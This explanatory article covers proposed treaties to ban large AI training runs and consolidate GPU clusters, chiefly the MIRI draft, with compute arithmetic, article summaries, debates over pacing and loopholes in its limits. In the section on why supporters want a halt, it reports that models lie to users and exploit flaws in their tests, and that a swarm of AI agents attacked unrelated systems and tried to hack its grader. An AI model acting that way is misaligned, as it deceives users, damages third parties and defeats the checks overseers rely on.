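# A treaty to limit advanced AI: banning large training runs and dismantling large GPU clusters

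## What the treaty would restrict, and the drafts that exist

A treaty to limit advanced AI is a proposed international agreement in which states would stop the development of more powerful AI by limiting the computing power used to train it. No such treaty is in force, but researchers and campaigners have written several drafts since 2023, some complete enough to include a withdrawal clause. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The agreement is meant to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge could take decades.

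### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model consists mostly of parameters, hundreds of billions of numbers or more that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, a computer runs data through it, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the parameters slightly, repeating this a very large number of times. Developers start with one huge run, called pre-training, which gives the model its general abilities. Further runs, called post-training, teach it skills such as holding a conversation or writing working code. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

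The drafts target training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, so fine-tuning an old model counts and prompting it does not. People could therefore keep using the AI they already have. But once catastrophically dangerous systems exist, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), states would also have to monitor inference, either by looking for forbidden workloads such as biological weapons development or by letting chips run only approved models. Scher and colleagues agree, and give this as a reason to stop early, since controls on inference would have to be more invasive than anything in their own text.

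Both kinds of work run on the same hardware, which will make inspectors' work harder. The usual chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which performs many simple calculations at once. GPUs were first sold for video games, but the ones in AI data centres are now specialised and expensive. A cluster is a group of these chips working on one job over fast links. Because chips differ in speed, the drafters measure clusters against a reference chip, NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 990 trillion half-precision operations per second at its peak. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents has the combined speed of 100 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

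### Why computing is the part a treaty can count

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists computing, data and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress. Data and algorithms are practically impossible to count, because anyone who holds a dataset can copy it and leave the original in place, and a new algorithm fits in an email.

Chips are physical and expensive. Sixteen H100s sold for roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a frontier developer needs thousands. Very few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced logic, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines this requires. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this concentration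 makes it feasible to monitor production and, in the worst case, halt it. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, gives a similar reason for targeting hardware, conceding that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

A second reason to limit computing is that a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can check the estimate, whereas nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, and they use computing as a stand-in. As methods improve, the same amount of computing yields a more capable model, so the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training.

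The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. The size of a training run is the total number of these steps:

$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{time}$$

The third term is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 1,000 H100s that achieve 40% of their peak speed and run for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds:

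$$1{,}000 \times (9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (2.59 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is the training limit in the MIRI draft, above which states would forbid a run. A run can reach the same total with fewer chips if it lasts longer. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach it in three days, 100 would need ten months, and 16 would need a little over five years. A limit on total FLOP is therefore hard to enforce without some rule about clusters. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be declared and monitored, so that an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be too slow to be worthwhile.

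Chips run faster when they handle numbers less precisely, so the operation count depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues count either the half-precision equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so that changing format can't make a run appear smaller. An earlier draft by Andrea Miotti uses single-precision operations, so the figure $10^{24}$, which appears in both drafts, does not mean quite the same thing in each.

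### From an op-ed to a treaty text

The idea of shutting down GPU clusters reached a wide public on 29 March 2023, when TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led research at MIRI. An open letter that week had asked AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky (2023) refused to sign, writing that the letter was "asking for too little". He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and the shutdown of the GPU clusters that carry them out. In the article's most notorious passage, on enforcement, he wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. The op-ed did not include treaty text, numerical limits or a proposed agency.

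*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written while Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture, proposes two thresholds for computing power. States would ban AI development above the "Moratorium Threshold" and regulate it nationally above a much lower "Danger Threshold". They would also explicitly ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computing power was used to build them. The draft borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, another 2023 proposal.

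Unlike the later texts, this one bans possessing and using systems above the cap, as well as developing them. Read literally, that would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale and which MIRI lists as the first model to pass $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times Miotti's cap. The text also creates no agency to run the treaty. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, meet once a year in Geneva, and negotiate in good faith about creating an agency. The text no longer includes the shutdown of clusters.

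MIRI's first full text came out in September 2025 alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Under MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties and a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority would decide most questions. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, says that its writers are not policy experts and "possibly made some foolish mistakes".

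Two months later, on 18 November 2025, MIRI published the version by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, called the MIRI draft here. It keeps much of the September wording but replaces the 15-member council with a council of two, the United States and China, who act by consensus and can each veto the technical staff. Other parties may be invited to debate but cannot vote. Scher and colleagues argue that a smaller council can change the rules faster and that no agreement would be viable without those two states. Under the September text, a medium-sized training run was approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days; the MIRI draft requires inspectors from both countries to be physically present and approve the run in writing. The September agency kept declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, whereas the new technical body passes the information to the US and Chinese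 governments.

| Draft | What it bans | Existing clusters | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs, with no end date | Shut down | No agency named |
| Miotti, November 2023 | AI systems above a compute cap; human-level AI and superintelligence by name | States report large concentrations; the chips stay | An agency still to be negotiated; yearly conferences until then |
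| MIRI, September 2025 | Superintelligence; training above a limit; some research | States gather them into declared facilities; operators switch off any that inspectors cannot verify | A new agency under a 15-member council |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | The same, with narrower wording on research | The same | A two-member council (United States and China) and a technical body |

The provisions in the third column have changed a lot since the TIME article. Under either MIRI text, most existing chips would remain in use for permitted work under supervision, and states would destroy only the chips they chose to retire.

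Other groups published proposals in 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten compared four of them. Their training limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The MIRI draft is the strictest, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, a later proposal by Miotti and co-authors, are tied as the loosest. Those two also cap computing speed, at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in Aguirre's proposal and 10,000 in Miotti's. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, four of which deal only with verification, only the MIRI draft requires states to gather their chips into monitored facilities. They also fault the drafters for putting far more thought into monitoring declared chips than into finding hidden ones.

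Writers in 2026 have mostly built on the November text. *The Closing Window* uses it as the model for what governments would need to be able to impose, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines how to check its research ban. Scher and colleagues presented the paper again at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, with the same training limits and 16-chip rule. The newest proposal, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), is framed less drastically. It argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

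In June, Miotti (2026), now head of the campaign group ControlAI, was still arguing for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Politicians have started with national law. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported for TIME that by September there were bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the United States and Britain. In the American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a domestic ban with prison terms of up to 20 years, plus a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Its only link to a treaty is a provision that would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

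### The MIRI draft, article by article

The agreement has fifteen articles, which MIRI summarises along these lines.

- Article I: The parties promise not to build or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so, and to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against it elsewhere.
- Article II: Definitions, including the numerical thresholds.
- Article III: The Executive Council of the United States and China, and beneath it the Coalition Technical Body, whose Director-General can change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency.
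- Article IV: The ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a stricter limit on post-training, and below them a monitored band in which developers need approval and accept inspection.
- Article V: States move every cluster above the 16-chip threshold into declared facilities, sites that they report to the technical body and open to inspectors.
- Article VI: The technical body monitors chip factories and tracks what they produce. A factory that it cannot monitor stops making AI chips.
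- Article VII: Inspectors check what the declared chips are doing, and operators shut down those that nobody can verify.
- Article VIII: Limits on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier, such as methods for training across scattered computers. Narrow applications like medical diagnosis stay legal.
- Article IX: Each state gives a domestic agency the job of enforcing the research limits.
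- Article X: Shared intelligence, protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. The United States and China also keep watch with their own satellites and intercepts, known in arms control as national technical means.
- Article XI: A state that receives a complaint has five days to respond, after which the Council may arbitrate.
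- Article XII: Measures against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, from sanctions up to targeted cyber or military attack as a last resort.
- Article XIII: The technical body tests new models so that it can adjust the thresholds, and keeps the details secret by default.
- Article XIV: Amendments need consensus on the Council. The parties review the agreement every three years.
- Article XV: A state may leave on twelve months' notice, and must cooperate while the others make sure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

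Scher and colleagues call the figures in these articles "best-guess numbers" and say they left them in to make the text feel more concrete. They point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no such detail; each country settled its inspection arrangements separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the September version, MIRI asked readers more bluntly to treat the quantities "only as guesses" that would need further study before anyone signed.

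## The basic prohibition, and the case for and against it

Article I of the MIRI draft forbids the parties even to seek superintelligence, "by any means". It is the purpose clause, a general promise that the other fourteen articles carry out, and it contains no numbers.

Scher and colleagues took as their model Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others acquire them. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining that treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues wanted something stronger because they think a single superintelligence, built by anyone, would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Parties to their treaty would therefore have to assist, or not impede, measures against development in states that stay outside. Those states would also be barred from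 owning AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.

Another precedent is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. That wording doesn't cover a weapon made by accident. Developers might well build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) without knowing in advance that they would, so Scher and colleagues added a promise not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI".

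### Banning the outcome and banning the input

Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This clearly shows what the parties fear, but it is nearly useless as a test, because no inspector can apply it to a system that does not exist yet, and testing a finished one may come too late. Any ban on superintelligence alone has the same problem, including the one Miotti urged in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

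In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates AI development that states should prohibit from development they should only manage. Aguirre argues that a prohibition needs definitions that are as crisp as possible, and verification and enforcement that work in practice. Large amounts of computing power, which Aguirre likens to enriched uranium, meet that standard fairly well.

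Inspectors can therefore check compliance with a ban on large training runs, but the amount of computing is only a proxy for danger. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, four times the MIRI limit, but is not superintelligent. The limit could also miss a dangerous model if someone finds a method that reaches dangerous abilities with less computing.

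Scher and colleagues link the two bans with a presumption in the definitions. If AI development breaks the limits in Article IV and the technical body has not explicitly authorised it, the parties assume that its aim is superintelligence. Suppose inspectors find that a company has carried out an unapproved run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the company says that it was building a translation system. An accusing state would have to show only the size of the run and the missing approval, not what the engineers intended. The run would then count as an attempt to build superintelligence, which breaks Article I and exposes those responsible to the measures in Article XII.

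Singapore's drug law similarly presumes that a person holding more than a set weight of a drug is a trafficker unless they can prove otherwise. The MIRI presumption has no such exception. A company that carelessly exceeded the limit would be treated the same as one racing to build superintelligence, and would have to rely on its government to try to resolve the matter through the dispute procedure in Article XI.

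The ban on the outcome is still useful because "by any means" covers a superintelligence built below the training limit, or by some method other than today's neural networks. Scher and colleagues also defined AI broadly, because a treaty against machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for a new approach outside its wording. They admit that the definition may be too broad and needs refining so that it does not cover spellcheckers. But for anything that the numerical limits and research rules miss, inspectors still have only a definition they cannot apply in time.

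### Why supporters want a halt

The case for a halt starts with alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers do not write a modern model's goals, and nobody can read its parameters and say how it would act in a new situation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concedes that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models (Olson, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, 2026).

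Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still find prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and models still exploit flaws in their tests and lie to users. The researchers expect the harder problems to appear only once AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

That evidence dates from 2025, and a worse incident has occurred since. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

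Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so Scher and colleagues conclude that the limit should be well below any plausible danger point. They also say states should impose it soon, before chips spread further and governments start building secret facilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström's analogy, the driver has to stop, not just slow to 50, because the driver has no idea where the edge is.

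A company that accepts all of this still has a reason to carry on, because its competitors will. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their main point about competition, as summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

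Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, they estimated that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Anthropic has similarly written that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among several well-resourced labs in several countries, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

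The case for a ban doesn't require certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone, although MIRI's preamble reads as if its writers have little doubt. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance is enough. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. They add that nuclear regulators impose strict rules against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is fair if the 10% figure is sound, but that figure is an opinion about something that has never happened, and most respondents gave a lower one.

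### The costs, and the doubts about the danger

Scher and colleagues themselves list many of their treaty's drawbacks. It would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead. It would also create openings for authoritarian abuse, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets.

The treaty could mean giving up enormous benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's models and that developers could go on building narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. This answers only part of the objection, because much of what Amodei hopes for would presumably come from general models more capable than today's, which the treaty forbids, and many patients would die before a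 halt lasting decades ended. Scher and colleagues also argue that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction, which will persuade only someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility.

Amodei takes the danger seriously but rejects a halt. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He also disputed the classic argument that AI will inevitably seek power, because it assumes a machine that single-mindedly pursues one goal, and real models do not behave like that. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the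 right choices can make the risks "very small".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this happy outcome more than he argues for it. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face incident also fits poorly with the January essay, since he describes the agents there as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The incident weakens the claim that real models are nothing like the theory, though one incident does not prove the old argument right.

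Much of the disagreement is about how much extra time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. AI companies hope to shorten the wait by getting AI to do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones brings back the danger the research was supposed to remove.

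Another objection is that a government could abuse the power that inspections and research controls would give it. Scher and colleagues accept this, but answer that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and restrict some nuclear research. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company would build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This comparison assumes that superintelligence is close and that somebody would manage to control it. A reader who expects neither would think the treaty adds surveillance powers for very little benefit.

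Another objection is that a ban could let a rival overtake the United States. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues more generally that states are unlikely to restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage, especially when they cannot confirm that a rival is doing the same. Scher and colleagues agree that states distrust each other, which is why so much of their text deals with inspection. Their treaty would also bind China, so the United States would give up its lead without handing it to anyone, but it is unclear whether China would sign.

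Some critics doubt that an American lead is worth as much as its defenders suppose. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slight advantage in one model would become military domination, and why the calculation leaves out manufacturing, energy and alliances. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that a slowdown by the United States alone would also slow China. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and they would have less capable models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

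### Pacing, and a ladder of weaker agreements

Amodei's alternative is pacing, or slowing AI development without stopping it. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had changed his mind, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI had begun to speed up the work of building the next AI (recursive self-improvement).

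He still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models, he writes, are a "gold mine" for such research. This is a good argument against a pause in 2023 but a weaker one against a treaty now, since the MIRI draft would leave today's models available to study.

The essay sets out three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. For this last step Amodei described a ladder of possible agreements, which Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found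 rare agreement on safety*, reported for the Associated Press. From easiest to hardest, governments could:

- ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons;
- test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body;
- set a speed limit on AI that improves itself;
- substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, in a "full pacing, or even 'pause'".

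The first two would leave developers free to train models of any size. Testing before release would also miss models that a company keeps for its own research, which is where self-improvement happens. The speed limit is the first rung that would slow AI development. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent, and argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The top rung comes closest to the MIRI draft, but even there governments could agree to a slower rate without forbidding any particular training run.

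Other laboratory heads responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", and that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed, but said that pacing does not mean stopping. Huamani and Chan report that he expects progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. Altman thought these well worth it, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

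Amodei suggested that the US government exempt the leading labs from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied that companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", and objected to a few powerful labs in one country deciding how fast everyone may develop AI. In a related complaint, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A treaty is less open to these objections because governments would set the limits, although only two governments would have a vote in MIRI's version.

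Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world, because it would take so much cooperation between companies and governments. She suggested holding AI companies responsible for the risks they create and limiting the electricity and water available to data centres. Her doubt applies to Amodei's upper rungs, and more strongly to the MIRI draft, which would require more cooperation than any of them. Time is another difficulty. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate, and argues that a deal on AI would look more like the hurried diplomacy of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

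Nobody had said what pacing meant in practice, a problem Leicht (2026) raised on 18 November in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He still preferred pacing to a pause, which he thinks might only mean resuming later from a worse position. Twelve days later, in his second essay, Amodei suggested that governments impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment.

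Lifland estimated that if governments applied the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Applying Anthropic's 14 days throughout would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they are much shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. Häggström decided that the comparison to a car slowing down in fog had been too generous, and that the car was slowing only to 85.

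In his second essay, Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so the top of his own ladder seems rather theoretical. He adds, though, that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

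## The ban on large training runs

Article IV of the MIRI draft sets three compute thresholds for training. States would forbid any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP and any post-training run above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Smaller runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need advance approval. Below that, anyone could train a model without telling the technical body.

The lowest figure, $10^{22}$ FLOP, protects hobbyists. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach it, and Scher and colleagues think nobody would do so by accident while training a small, legal model. Models of this size have so far seemed harmless. The researchers set the highest figure, $10^{24}$ FLOP, a little below the roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025. They did not expect a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP by the methods of the time to be dangerous, and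 they wanted a margin in case those methods improved.

The middle figure applies mainly to old models. Under Article II, any further training of an AI that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. Without that rule, a company could take a model already trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP and legally train it with almost $10^{24}$ more. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above $10^{24}$ FLOP in mid-2025, so companies would have many models to start from.

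The drafters' notes describe the post-training limit as applying only to old models, but Article IV bans "any post-training run" above it, which would include runs on new models. A developer who had used $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for pre-training could not follow it with $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of reinforcement learning, although the total is well under $10^{24}$. The drafters would need to correct either the article or the notes before anyone signed the treaty.

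### The precedent for a numerical cap

Scher and colleagues prefer numerical limits because states can dispute the meaning of a word like "dangerous". Their closest precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The cap made it harder to develop larger warheads, but both countries kept the large ones they already had. Similarly, under the MIRI limit, people could keep using existing models that nobody would be allowed to train again.

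The history of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty suggests that governments can still dispute compliance when a treaty sets a numerical limit. American scientists had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure yields. The negotiators had expected some error, and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The MIRI draft has no such margin, so even a training run slightly over its limit would be presumed to be an attempt at superintelligence.

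The MIRI limit would also ban training runs of a size that developers already do. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships.

### One run, from report to final checkpoint

Suppose a French company wants to train a model for legal translation with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about two weeks. The run would fall in the monitored band, between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP.

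France has to report the run to the technical body before it starts. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body's staff look at the data under supervision, and a log records what they open, because the data may contain trade secrets or personal information. They can refuse the run if the company does not give them enough access. Engineers often make adjustments during a run, so the staff also approve a set of small changes in advance, and the company reports each one it makes.

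Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the data centre. They check that the code uses only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. A new technique would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or ask for changes.

During training, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause of that run, or of every run of the same kind, for as long as it thinks necessary. When training ends, it can also ask for the finished model.

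A French company might reasonably dislike this procedure. MIRI's September text let a state appeal against excessive delays, but the November draft sets no deadline for the inspectors and allows no appeal, so an American inspector could indefinitely hold up a competitor of an American company. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, which protects the company a little. But the technical body can still demand the model itself, and it shares information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments.

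Inspectors would also have many training runs to review. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, counted at least 324 models that had probably passed $10^{23}$ FLOP by May 2025. The treaty would require separate approval for every training run above a tenth of that, $10^{22}$ FLOP, including experimental runs. Epoch AI also found that final training runs made up a small share of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, used for research and development. Much of the rest goes on experiments. The treaty would make many of these experiments pointless, since nobody could build the large models they were preparing for, but each remaining one above the threshold would still need inspectors from two countries.

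### Exemptions

The technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its Director-General considers safe. An exempt run in the monitored band goes ahead by default. An exemption can also allow a run above $10^{24}$ FLOP under supervision. MIRI's September version required a two-thirds vote of the council for any exemption. Under the November draft, the Director-General decides, and either the United States or China can veto the decision.

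Article IV has no ceiling for exempt runs and no test of what makes an activity safe. A company could apply for the medical exemption to train a fairly general model that reads patients' records, discusses symptoms and searches the scientific literature. The Director-General would have to decide whether the model was too general before anyone had trained it.

A ceiling of $10^{25}$ FLOP on exempt runs might restrict narrow AI very little. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed models above that level and found 33. None was an image, audio, biology or game-playing model, although a few video generators had probably passed that level. The ceiling would therefore have allowed most of the specialised models that Epoch looked for.

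### What counts as one run

Article II measures a training run by its raw operation count or its half-precision equivalent, whichever is higher. If the conversion depends on the number of bits, as it does in the draft's formula for chip speed, a run of $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ 8-bit operations would be equivalent to only $0.75 \times 10^{24}$ at half precision (16 bits), but it would be illegal because the higher raw count applies. A run of $0.8 \times 10^{24}$ 32-bit operations would also be illegal, because it would convert to $1.6 \times 10^{24}$. The rule is harsh on developers who use low precision, since each of their operations does less work but still counts in full.

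The draft is much weaker on successive runs, because neither Article II nor Article IV has a rule for adding up runs on the same model. A laboratory could train a model with $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, save the parameters, and start the next run from them. After 120 such runs, the model would have had more than $10^{24}$ FLOP of training, and the laboratory would never have reported anything. The technical body would probably call this a single run, but the laboratory would probably disagree. The EU's threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training. MIRI could easily copy that rule, but it would also have to decide how to apply it to existing models, many of which are already far above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

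Adding up runs gets harder when a model combines separately trained models. A developer can train two models with $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP each, then merge them by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computing. The merged model draws on $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training, but neither run broke the limit. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to get frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model after training it.

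In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger, model. The larger model's answers come from inference, so the MIRI draft would not count the computing that produced them. Nor would it count the computing used to produce synthetic data, which is training data written by an AI. A company could use a $10^{26}$ FLOP model from before the treaty to write training data for a new model, and only the new model's training would count towards the limit. The approval procedure gives some protection, though nobody would check training runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP. Inspectors would see the data, and the technical body could keep data generation off the whitelist because the draft includes it among the methods of AI development.

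Reinforcement learning causes the most awkward problem. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is a kind of inference, and it can take most of the computing. Article II names reinforcement learning as training and covers the whole computational process, so the attempts should count. But a developer could make and grade all the attempts in March, store the best ones, and fine-tune the model on them in April. The attempts would then look like synthetic data, and computing used to generate synthetic data does not count toward the limit. To close this gap, the drafters would have to state explicitly that computing used to generate training material counts as training.

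### The limits beside today's models and laws

The table compares the MIRI limit with some well-known models and two legal thresholds. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, and those for the other models come from Epoch. Most are estimates, because developers rarely publish the number.

| Model or legal threshold | Training FLOP | Multiple of the MIRI limit |
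|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | 3 |
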